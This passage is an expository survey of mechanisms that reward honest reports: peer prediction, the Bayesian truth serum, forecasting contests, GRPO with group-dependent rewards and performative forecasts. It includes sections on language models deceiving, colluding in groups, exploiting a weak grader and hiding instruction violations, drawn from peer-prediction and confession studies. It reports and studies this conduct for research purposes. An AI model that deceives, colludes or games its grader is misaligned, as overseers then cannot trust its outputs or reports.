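The guarantee also covers only expected scores. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that the guarantee assumes agents value each extra point equally. If Ann wins a prize for any score above −0.5, she can't win by honestly reporting a bad experience, but lying gives her a 54% chance. Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger condition, under which, for any possible score, honest reporting gives an agent at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. They find that no existing mechanism meets this condition without strong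 assumptions, and construct one that does when signals have two values.

### When everyone gives the same report

If Bob always reports "good", whatever his experience, Ann earns −0.34 by reporting "good" and −0.62 by reporting "bad". It is therefore also an equilibrium for both raters to always report "good". Their reports then convey nothing about the product, yet each rater earns −0.34, compared with −0.63 on average for honesty. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the original method, because honesty is only one of many equilibria and uninformative ones can pay at least as well.

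With three or more raters, the principal can charge each rater an amount equal to another rater's score. Miller and colleagues introduce this charge to balance the budget. Because the payments add up to zero, the raters also can't all gain by colluding. In the example, honesty and always reporting "good" then pay the same on average, but the uninformative equilibrium still exists.

### The Bayesian truth serum

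The original method also requires the principal to know the probabilities behind the forecasts. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, requires only that the respondents share them. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. A respondent who answers $k$ receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

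Here $\bar x_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is the share that this respondent predicted, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer $k$. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term is a log score for the prediction, with a positive weight $\alpha$.

After a bad experience, Ann expects 46% of people to have had one. People with good experiences predict only 29%, so she expects "bad" to be more common than people predict on average. In a large group of honest respondents, her expected score from the first term is 0.15 if she reports "bad" and −0.19 if she reports "good". After a good experience, her expected score is 0.04 for "good" and −0.34 for "bad".

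Suppose instead that everyone ignores the product and says "good" at random 65% of the time. Everyone then predicts 65%, both answers are as common as predicted, and everyone scores 0. This is an equilibrium, but it no longer gives higher scores than honesty. When everyone is honest, the first term averages about 0.08 and the sum in the second term averages about −0.08, so honesty gives a higher average score if $\alpha$ is below 1 and the same score if $\alpha$ is 1.

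According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers have applied the method to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many mechanisms that followed it and suggests that simpler ones may be easier to test and use.

### Letting an expert make the predictions

A method published by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu in 2023 doesn't ask raters to predict anything, and the principal doesn't need to know the probabilities. A third participant, the expert, predicts the report of one rater (the target) before and after seeing the report of another (the source). In the version used for language models below, a source that reports $A_s$ when the target reports $A_t$ receives

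$$\ln \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln \Pr(A_t)$$

The expert earns the log score of both predictions, so it does best by stating them honestly. If everyone is honest, the source's average payment is the mutual information between the two reports, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In the product example, this payment is about 0.015. If both raters always report "good", the expert is already certain of the target's report, so the source earns 0.

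This result depends on the expert knowing what the raters are doing. If the expert still expected honest reports, it would raise its forecast from 65% to 71% after hearing "good" from the source. Two raters who always reported "good" would then earn $\ln(0.71/0.65) \approx 0.09$ each time, six times as much as honest raters.

Even a well-informed expert can't make honest reports score higher than every alternative. If both raters swap the words "good" and "bad", their reports are just as informative about each other, so they get the same reward as honest raters.

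### Errors that everyone shares

Peer prediction rewards information that helps predict other reports, whether or not it is true. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two language models each have independent evidence that is right 70% of the time. Both have also read the same web page, which is no more reliable than a coin toss. If both models report their own evidence, they agree 58% of the time and each earns about 0.013 on average. If both repeat the page, they always agree and each earns $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Neither gains by switching to its own evidence, because that evidence doesn't help predict what the other model will report.

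Miller and colleagues describe a similar problem on a review panel with economists and computer scientists. An economist who can guess what the computer scientists will think has a reason to shift her report toward their view. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for each kind of information separately, so that nothing a rater leaves out would help predict the next report. For the two models, this would mean asking separately what the page says and what their own evidence shows.

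No such question helps if the models believe the page. Their honest reports are then wrong, but the principal sees the same agreement it would see if they were all right. Models trained on similar data are likely to share some of these errors. Using models from different developers helps only as far as their errors differ, and the judges on the panels tested by Yue and Vance and by Zhou often made the same mistakes.

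### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the expert method to evaluate and train language models. Several participant models answer a question, and each serves as a source with every other model as its target. The expert is another language model, usually a small one. It receives three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, then the new question and the source's answer. Qiu and colleagues compute the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer, including the written reasoning. They repeat this without any of the source's answers, and the difference in log probability is the source's score.

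Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on the probability of every combination of answers. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher average reward. The theorem makes the same claim for experts, but the proof covers only participants. An expert would get a higher reward if everyone always gave the same answer, because it could predict that answer perfectly. The theorem also assumes that a lie depends only on the participant's own answer, so it doesn't cover models that coordinate on something else, such as the web page.

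The second theorem allows priors to differ, provided that participants and experts draw them independently from the same distribution. It also requires two bounds, $I_0$ on how strongly one answer can predict another and $L_0$ on how far two priors can disagree about an answer. Let $B$ be the sum of these two bounds and $N$ the number of possible answers. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating from honesty when the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

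$$16\,\frac{B}{\epsilon}\,\ln\left(\frac{N}{\delta}+\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)$$

Suppose $B = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the theorem requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem gives no guarantee for experiments with a handful of models.

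### Training with a tiny expert

The participants in the training experiment were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. Qiu and colleagues drew the questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs.

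This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having either SmolLM-135M or a 7B model grade the answers directly. But three of the four participants were honest by design, so the experiment tested only whether honesty is rewarded among mostly honest peers, not whether a group of models would reach the honest equilibrium by training together.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from convincing false ones. When the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the model grading them, direct grading did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. The suggested explanation is that a weak expert gains more from an honest answer because it has to rely on the source, whereas a strong expert can work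 out the answer alone. The same trend appeared with the model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human feedback, which had learned to mislead without being told to.

The advantage of small experts also has a drawback. The table shows how the scores correlate with whether the answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
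|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues note that even good scores tend to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation. They recommend testing candidate experts on questions with known answers before choosing one, so the method still requires some correct answers.

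In comparisons between an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest answer scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Collusion remains an open problem, and neither theorem rules out a group of models gaining by deceiving together. With four Llama participants and a 7B expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360M expert, honest answers mostly still earned more, even with three deceptive participants.

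### Rewarding confessions

A model can also report on its own conduct, including whether it followed its instructions or took a shortcut. If admitting a shortcut lowers the reward for the answer, the model has a reason to hide it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that removes this reason. After answering, the model receives a further request to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades this confession for honesty alone, and the grade never affects the reward for the answer.

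The separation keeps the model from being penalized for an admission, but it doesn't make honesty the best response. The grader must also reward true accounts more than false ones. If it rewarded every admission, for example, the model would do best by confessing to things it hadn't done. OpenAI argues that confessions tend to be honest because a true account, backed by evidence, is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the grader. This is an assumption about how hard it is to lie, not a theorem like those for peer prediction.

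OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of all its answers. If it had broken instructions in 20% of its answers, for instance, it would have failed to confess to 22% of those violations. OpenAI found that most of the unconfessed violations came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

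In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to write answers that exploited the grader, and their grades rose while their true quality fell. Over the same period, its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. Admitting the exploit was apparently an easier way to earn the confession reward than deceiving the grader again.

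OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with little computation and data, and presents confessions as a way to detect misbehavior, not prevent it. If developers penalized the admitted behavior in later training, a model that took this into account would again have a reason to hide it.

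## Contests with a single winner

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for an agent that wants a high expected score. In a contest with one prize, the agent wants to outscore everyone else instead, and an honest report may not be the best way to do that. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her only rival reports 0.9. If she honestly reports 0.8, she expects to win with a probability of only 20%, because she outscores her rival only if the event doesn't happen. Reporting 0.95 would raise that probability to 80%, because she would then win whenever the event happens.

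| Her report | Expected Brier score | She wins if | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | −0.16 | the event doesn't happen | 20% |
| 1 | −0.20 | the event happens | 80% |

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score but makes her four times as likely to win. It also shows that the problem can arise with any number of rivals and questions. For instance, if everyone agrees on all the questions but one, that question decides the contest.

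In a contest, the rivals set a pass mark, and changing the scoring rule can't make honesty strictly best. On a single yes-or-no question with the rivals' reports fixed, a report has four possible results: it always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. Since there are infinitely many possible reports, many of them must have the same chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues extend this argument to any number of questions, proving that honesty can't be strictly best in any contest where the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. A contest that makes honesty strictly best must therefore choose its winner partly by chance.

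### More entrants and more questions

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modeled forecasters who care both about their score and about beating someone else. Such forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. A principal who treats these reports as the forecasters' true beliefs will think that well-calibrated forecasters are overconfident, but one who understands the incentive can correct for the exaggeration.

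Adding a third entrant can leave an honest forecaster with no chance of winning. If an event has a 50% chance of happening and her two rivals report 0.1 and 0.9, one of them will always be closer to the outcome than her honest report of 0.5. She can win half the time by reporting 0 or 1 instead.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that asking many questions does not guarantee honest forecasts when one forecaster is much better informed than her rivals, though many people have assumed it does. In the paper's model, every event has a probability of either $p$ or $1-p$. One forecaster knows which, and her rivals know only that the two are equally likely.

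Suppose $p = 0.1$ and the rivals honestly report 0.5 every time. Their average Brier loss is 0.25 whatever the outcomes. If the better forecaster gives probability $r$ to the more likely result of each event, she beats them when that result occurs in more than a fraction $(r + 0.5)/2$ of the events. The table shows her chance of winning.

| Probability she gives to the likelier result | Share of events that must go that way | Chance of winning, 9 questions | Chance of winning, 32 questions |
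|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | More than 70% | 94.7% | 99.92% |
| 0.7 | More than 60% | 99.2% | Over 99.999% |

The leader gains by reporting a probability closer to 0.5 than she believes, because this protects her lead against bad luck. Monroe and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on $p$ and the number of questions, a report halfway between her belief and 0.5 wins whenever a nearly honest report would, and in some other cases. There is then no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly honest, however many questions the contest has.

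The incentive also appears weak in the table's long contests. With 32 questions, the best forecaster gains less than 0.1 percentage points by misreporting every probability by 0.2. A person who works out the best strategy would still misreport, but so small a gain would hardly affect a system that learns from wins and losses.

Monroe and colleagues also find a case in which forecasters do best by reporting almost honestly. If two forecasters are about equally good and unsure of each other's reports, each small increase in score on one question raises the chance of winning by almost the same amount, so maximizing the chance of winning is almost the same as maximizing the score. The remaining distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions.

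The theorem requires the gap between the two total scores to have a standard deviation above 4. If the gap on each question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the contest needs more than 400 independent questions. But over that many questions, even a small difference in skill can put one forecaster clearly ahead, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

Monroe and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that exaggeration returns when there are more than two good forecasters. Each has to beat the best of the others, who will probably have been lucky, so a typical score isn't enough to win.

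### Evidence from real competitions

The clearest evidence comes from a 2017 contest to predict the US college basketball tournament, held on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes.

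*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) lists 442 forecasters and 2,278 yes-or-no events for this contest. However, 2,278 is the number of possible pairings among 68 teams, and a knockout tournament of that size has only 67 games. The contest therefore had far more forecasters than outcomes, and the theory predicts the most exaggeration under that condition.

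Monroe and colleagues cite one other case, which the blogger Scott Alexander described in a review of forecasts for 2022. Such accounts show that some successful contestants misreport on purpose, but not how common this is, because contestants who exaggerate and lose rarely get interviewed.

Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the principal. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that methods of combining forecasts that outperform simple averages in practice can take advantage of honest reports. Contestants also spend effort predicting their rivals that they could have spent on the question.

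### Awarding the prize by lottery

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster according to how far she beats the others' average. Witkowski and colleagues turn this payment into a chance of winning a single prize. If $S$ is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score plus 1, forecaster $i$ out of $n$ wins with probability

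$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(S(p_i, y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S(p_j, y)\right)$$

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with their score relative to the others' scores. The chances are never negative and always add up to 1.

Honesty is again the best strategy because the forecaster's chance of winning increases linearly with her own score, and her report doesn't affect the rest of the formula. In the opening example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 now expects to win 50.5% of the time if she is honest and 48.5% if she reports 1. Honesty remains best even if she thinks her rivals know more than she does. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter because she can only win or lose.

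The formula has to subtract the other scores, because dividing by them would bring back the incentive to misreport. Suppose two forecasters each win with a probability equal to their share of the combined score. One believes the event has a probability of 0.5 and knows that her rival will report 1. She wins 71% of the time if she reports 0.5, but 74% if she reports 0.8. When the event doesn't happen, her rival scores 0 and she wins with almost any report, so she can choose her report to improve her chances when the event does happen.

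The lottery's drawback is that it often picks someone other than the most accurate forecaster. More accurate forecasters have better chances, but nobody's chance can exceed $2/n$, which is 2% in a contest with 100 entrants. Misreporting by $d$ also carries little penalty, lowering the chance of winning by only $d^2/n$. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that strictly rewards honesty picks the more accurate forecaster more often than this lottery does. They also show that the score must be bounded, which rules out the log score.

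With several questions, the principal can average each forecaster's chances of winning over all of them. Honest reporting is then still strictly best, even if the events are related, but no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$.

Witkowski and colleagues find the best forecaster more reliably by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A better forecaster has a better chance in each lottery, so if the events are independent, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

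The event-by-event lottery makes honesty strictly best only if forecasters also regard the events as independent. Each forecaster must believe that learning the result of one event, and the reports on it, would not change her beliefs about the others. Improving her chance in any one lottery then always improves her chance of winning overall. If the events are related, one outcome may tend to occur when the contest is close and a single point matters most. She then has a reason to overstate the probability of that outcome, as she would under a score whose weights depend on the outcome.

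### Finding the best forecaster with fewer questions

With many entrants, the event-by-event lottery needs many events to pick out the best forecaster reliably. Suppose one forecaster is always right and her 99 rivals are always wrong. She wins each lottery only 2% of the time, while each rival wins almost 1% of the time, so after a few dozen events a lucky rival may well be ahead. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events needed grows at least in proportion to $n \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of entrants.

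They propose a rule called multiplicative weights, which comes from the theory of online learning. It looks at each forecaster's total score $T_i$ over all the events and picks forecaster $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\eta T_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta T_j}}$$

The principal sets $\eta$ to a small positive number. One question can change a forecaster's total by at most 1, and the exponential is almost linear over such a short range. Each question therefore rewards her almost exactly according to her score, so she does best by being almost honest. Small advantages still add up over many questions. With $\eta = 0.0025$, a forecaster who leads a rival by 2,000 points is about 148 times as likely to win, yet for any report more than 0.01 from her belief, some other report is better whatever the other forecasters do.

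The table uses the guarantees to show how many independent events are enough for the winner to be, with 95% probability, within 0.1 of the best forecaster in mean squared distance from the true probabilities, though fewer events may also be enough.

| Rule | 100 entrants | 10,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if everyone were honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Event-by-event lottery, original analysis | 18 million | 272 billion |
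| Event-by-event lottery, analysis by Frongillo and colleagues | 444,000 | 68 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 258,000 |

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that under multiplicative weights, strategic behavior does not increase the number of events needed, apart from constant factors. The constant is about 100 here, which is large for anyone running a contest. The accuracy standard of 0.1 is also lax. A forecaster who misses every true probability by 0.3 has a mean squared distance of 0.09, so she could count as good enough even against a perfect rival. Tightening the standard to 0.01 would take 100 times as many events.

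All of these guarantees assume independent events. Suppose the events either all have a 25% chance or all have a 75% chance, and nobody knows which. The best forecast is 50% for every event, but if one rival always reports 25% and another always reports 75%, one of them will almost certainly beat it. More events don't help, because in effect the only uncertainty is which chance they all share.

Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, show that multiplicative weights still works if each event has strong ties to at most $b$ events, counting itself. The number of events required grows with $b^2$. Elections in the same state might form such a group. At the accuracy used in the table, learning all the results outside the group must change an event's probability by less than 0.005. A national swing toward one party could easily change it by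 more.

### Choosing models by rank

Machine-learning developers often run contests of this kind. During training, they save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores highest on a validation set. In population-based training, they train many models side by side and replace the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Public leaderboards rank models from different developers.

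Selecting the checkpoint with the best validation score can favor exaggeration by rewarding luck, even though checkpoints don't choose strategies to beat their rivals. Suppose every event in a validation set has an 80% chance, and one checkpoint always reports 0.8 while another always reports 1. The overconfident checkpoint gets the better Brier score if more than 90% of the events happen. The probability of this is 17% with 15 independent events, but only 0.2% with 100. A large validation set therefore mostly removes the problem, unless many of its questions depend on the same underlying events. Population-based training repeats the selection many times, so a small bias could build up.

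These predictions come from arithmetic, not from observations of trained models. The Kaggle evidence concerns a person who tuned a submission to win. Monroe and colleagues suggest, also from theory alone, that leaderboards should show less about the standings, because contestants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most to gain from misreporting.

### When GRPO becomes a tournament

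GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The lottery similarly subtracts the average of the others' scores, which is harmless because a forecaster can't affect them. But some rewards for language models depend on the whole group of answers. For example, a developer who wants varied answers might give each answer a bonus for differing from the others.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what GRPO does with such rewards. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that an answer $y$ can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other answers in its group can expect when $y$ is among them. For a group of $G$ answers, the expected update points in the direction

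$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{G-1}$$

Maximizing the group's average reward requires $\alpha = 1$, which gives an answer full credit for raising the others' rewards. If GRPO did not subtract the group average, $\alpha$ would be 0. Subtracting it makes $\alpha$ negative, which penalizes an answer for raising the others' rewards. In effect, each answer is rewarded for scoring above the average of the others, and these relative rewards always add up to zero.

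Rewards that depend on a single answer are unaffected, because $\text{ext}(y)$ is then a constant and doesn't favor any answer. Correctness rewards and RLCR are both of this kind. This is true of RLCR even when the model gives several answers at once, because the whole list is a single output.

The problem is worst with two samples. Suppose two answers are equally good and both earn a bonus if they differ. Their rewards are equal whether or not they differ, so subtracting the average leaves zero for both and the bonus has no effect. In larger groups, a bonus based on comparing pairs of answers keeps some of its proper weight but always less than half, such as 1/3 with four samples and 3/7 with eight.

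Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The model has to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so its answers should vary in the same proportions as the survey's. Each sampled answer receives a reward of twice its share in the survey, minus the fraction of the other samples that give the same answer. On average, this reward equals a constant minus the squared distance between the model's distribution and the survey's, so it is highest when the two distributions match, as with a Brier score.

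Suppose 60% of people answered "yes" and 40% "no". The table shows what happens with two samples.

| Samples | Rewards | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "yes" | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| "No" and "no" | −0.2 and −0.2 | 0 and 0 |

Only mixed pairs produce an update, and that update always favors "yes". The model therefore ends up always answering "yes", which lowers the average reward from 0.52 to 0.2. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, it would answer "yes" 80% of the time with groups of four, 73% with groups of eight, and 70% without subtracting the average.

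Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's reward, which sets $\alpha$ to 1. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps with each method and measured each model's error as its squared distance from the survey results on 510 new questions. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Method | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
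| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two samples, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were the same. These runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which biases forecasts. Restoring it gave a similar error of 0.508. Training without a group average gave an error of 0.131, between the other two, as the theory predicts.

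If a bonus treats both answers in a pair alike, tripling it makes GRPO's update exactly correct with four samples, but no increase works with two. If the reward is an answer's quality multiplied by its distance from the other answers, no single adjustment gives the correct update in general.

Gao and colleagues used a reward of this type on open-ended prompts, with two samples and three training runs per method. GRPO reduced the number of different answers among ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. But GRPO's individual answers were better, with an average quality of 9.04, compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO and 7.58 before training. A developer who checked only one answer per prompt would therefore have preferred the GRPO model, even though its answers had become less varied.

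## Forecasts that change what they predict

Strictly proper scoring rules were designed for forecasters who can't affect the event, such as the weatherman predicting rain in McCarthy's 1956 problem. Many forecasts do affect what they predict, and these are called performative. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a higher interest rate because it thinks the applicant is likely to default, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam.

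Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability $p$ that a city will run short of fuel. The higher her forecast, the more people fill their tanks, so the true probability becomes $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p$. If she reports 0.4, the true probability is also 0.4, so this is the only accurate report. But it doesn't have the best expected Brier score, which is now

$$-(p - f(p))^2 - f(p)(1 - f(p))$$

The first term is her loss from inaccuracy and the second is her loss from uncertainty. The second term was fixed when she couldn't affect the event, but now it depends on her report.

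| Report | True probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3750 | 0.0056 | 0.2344 | −0.2400 |
| 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.0014 | 0.2373 | **−0.2388** |
| 0.40 (accurate) | 0.4000 | 0 | 0.2400 | −0.2400 |
| 0.45 | 0.4125 | 0.0014 | 0.2423 | −0.2438 |

By reporting 0.35, she makes a shortage slightly less likely and therefore easier to predict, which gains her more than the inaccuracy costs.

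A report is a fixed point if $f(p) = p$, meaning it is accurate once its own influence is counted. Perdomo and colleagues define two other terms for prediction models in general, which can also be applied to a single forecast. A report is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when its influence is counted. It is performatively stable if no other report would score better against the probability that this report brings about. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. In the example, 0.35 is optimal and 0.4 is stable.

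### The pull toward predictable outcomes

The distortion grows quickly with the forecaster's influence. Let $s$ be the slope of $f$ (0.25 in the example), and let $0.5 + m$ be the true probability when she reports 0.5. The accurate report is $0.5 + m/(1-s)$, but the best report under the Brier score is $0.5 + m/(1-2s)$, rounded to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. These formulas match a biased-coin example in Perdomo and colleagues. At a slope of 0.5 or more, the best report is 0 or 1, except in ties. For instance, if the slope is 0.5 and the accurate report is 0.51, her best report is 1, although the event then has only a 75.5% chance.

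If a forecast makes its event less likely, the distortion goes the other way. Suppose warnings make people careful, so that the probability of an accident is $0.5 - 0.25p$. The accurate report is again 0.4, but the report with the best expected score is about 0.417. Exaggerating the danger lowers the true probability to about 0.396, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

Some events have several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it reports $p$, the probability of a run becomes

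$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper rule, an accurate report lying between others never has the best score among them, so 0.6 cannot be the best of the three. The Brier score gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same expected score, −0.09, although 0.1 leaves the bank fairly safe and 0.9 probably ruins it. The report with the highest expected score, −0.054, is 1, which makes a run 94.6% likely. No report near the low end scores above −0.078.

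### How large the error can be

In both examples, the best report is inaccurate, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is usually so. A small misreport barely reduces accuracy, because the loss grows with the square of the error, but it changes the event's predictability in proportion to the error. The accurate report can therefore be optimal only if changing it slightly has no influence on the event, or if the resulting change in predictability does not affect the expected score. With two outcomes, the second condition holds for the Brier score only at a probability of 0.5.

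Their Theorem 2 applies to any twice-differentiable strictly proper rule. If the influence $f$ is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the probability is zero that any report is both accurate and optimal. The theorem excludes reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and such a report can be both accurate and optimal if it is self-fulfilling.

The size of the error depends on the convex function $G$ behind the scoring rule, which gives an honest agent's expected score. For two outcomes, their bound for an optimal report is

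$$|p - f(p)| \;\leq\; \frac{|f'(p)|\;|G'(p)|}{G''(p)}$$

The first factor, $f'(p)$, measures how strongly the report moves the true probability. The second, $G'(p)$, measures how much the honest score changes as the event becomes more or less likely. Their product is divided by the curvature $G''(p)$, which measures how heavily the rule penalizes small inaccuracies. For the fuel shortage, these three values are 0.25, 0.3 and 2, which gives 0.0375, the gap between 0.35 and 0.3875. If the slope $f'(p)$ never exceeds some $L$ below 1, the distance between the best report and the fixed point is at most the largest possible error divided by $1 - L$.

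Under the Brier score, the error is at most half the largest slope. The log score has a tighter limit, about 0.22 times that slope, because it heavily penalizes inaccuracies near 0 and 1.

### Rules that nearly restore honesty

A principal who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a rule that makes $G'/G''$ small everywhere. For $G(p) = e^{Kp}/K$, this ratio is $1/K$ at every report. If the slope of $f$ is at most 0.25 and $K$ is 25, the best report is never more than 0.01 from the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues use this approach to prove that, for events with two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as desired.

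The rule is hard to use because the penalty for a small error is proportional to $e^{Kp}$. With $K = 25$, the penalty for the same error is about 485 million times as large near 0.9 as near 0.1. A human forecaster would receive a fortune or almost nothing depending on the question, and a model in training would hardly learn from errors at low probabilities. Theorem 6 shows that, for a given influence, any rule that guarantees an error of at most $\epsilon$ must have stakes that vary exponentially in $1/\epsilon$.

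The rule also gives the forecaster a preference about what happens, because an accurate forecaster always scores higher when the event is more likely. A forecaster asked about a bank run would therefore favor one. The principal could use a mirrored version of the rule that favors low probabilities, but would have to know in advance which outcome is better.

With more than two outcomes, even this solution is unavailable, because there are always different reports that would earn the same score if accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an influence under which moving from one such report toward another pushes the true probabilities toward a distribution with a higher score. An inaccurate report then scores higher than every accurate one. The construction works for any proper rule, and for weak influences the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the influence.

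To see how large errors might be, they simulated forecasts of events with five outcomes under the Brier score. In each run, the true probabilities were a randomly chosen linear function of the reported ones. Over 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, it was above 0.138. The errors tended to be larger when the accurate forecast was far from uniform. Randomly chosen functions are little evidence of how strongly real forecasts influence events, so the simulations show only that a sizable error doesn't require an unusual influence.

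### Penalizing misreports

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers a principal who can also audit the forecaster, for example by obtaining internal documents. Larger misreports are more likely to be caught, so the expected penalty grows with the square of the misreport. For the fuel shortage, let the expected penalty be $\frac{k}{2}(p - 0.4)^2$. The best report under the Brier score is then

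$$0.4 - \frac{0.05}{1+k}$$

The report is 0.35 without audits, 0.39 when $k = 4$ and 0.399 when $k = 49$. Heavier penalties bring it closer to the truth but never all the way. As before, this is because a penalty that grows with the square of the misreport is negligible for tiny misreports, whereas the gain from influence is not. Chan proves that some misreporting remains under every strictly proper rule in the model, unless the probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

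If the principal drops the scoring rule and pays the forecaster a fixed salary, the audit penalty is her only other incentive, and she does best by telling the exact truth. But the auditor must then be able to recognize any departure from the true probability, and a principal who can do that may not need the forecast. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

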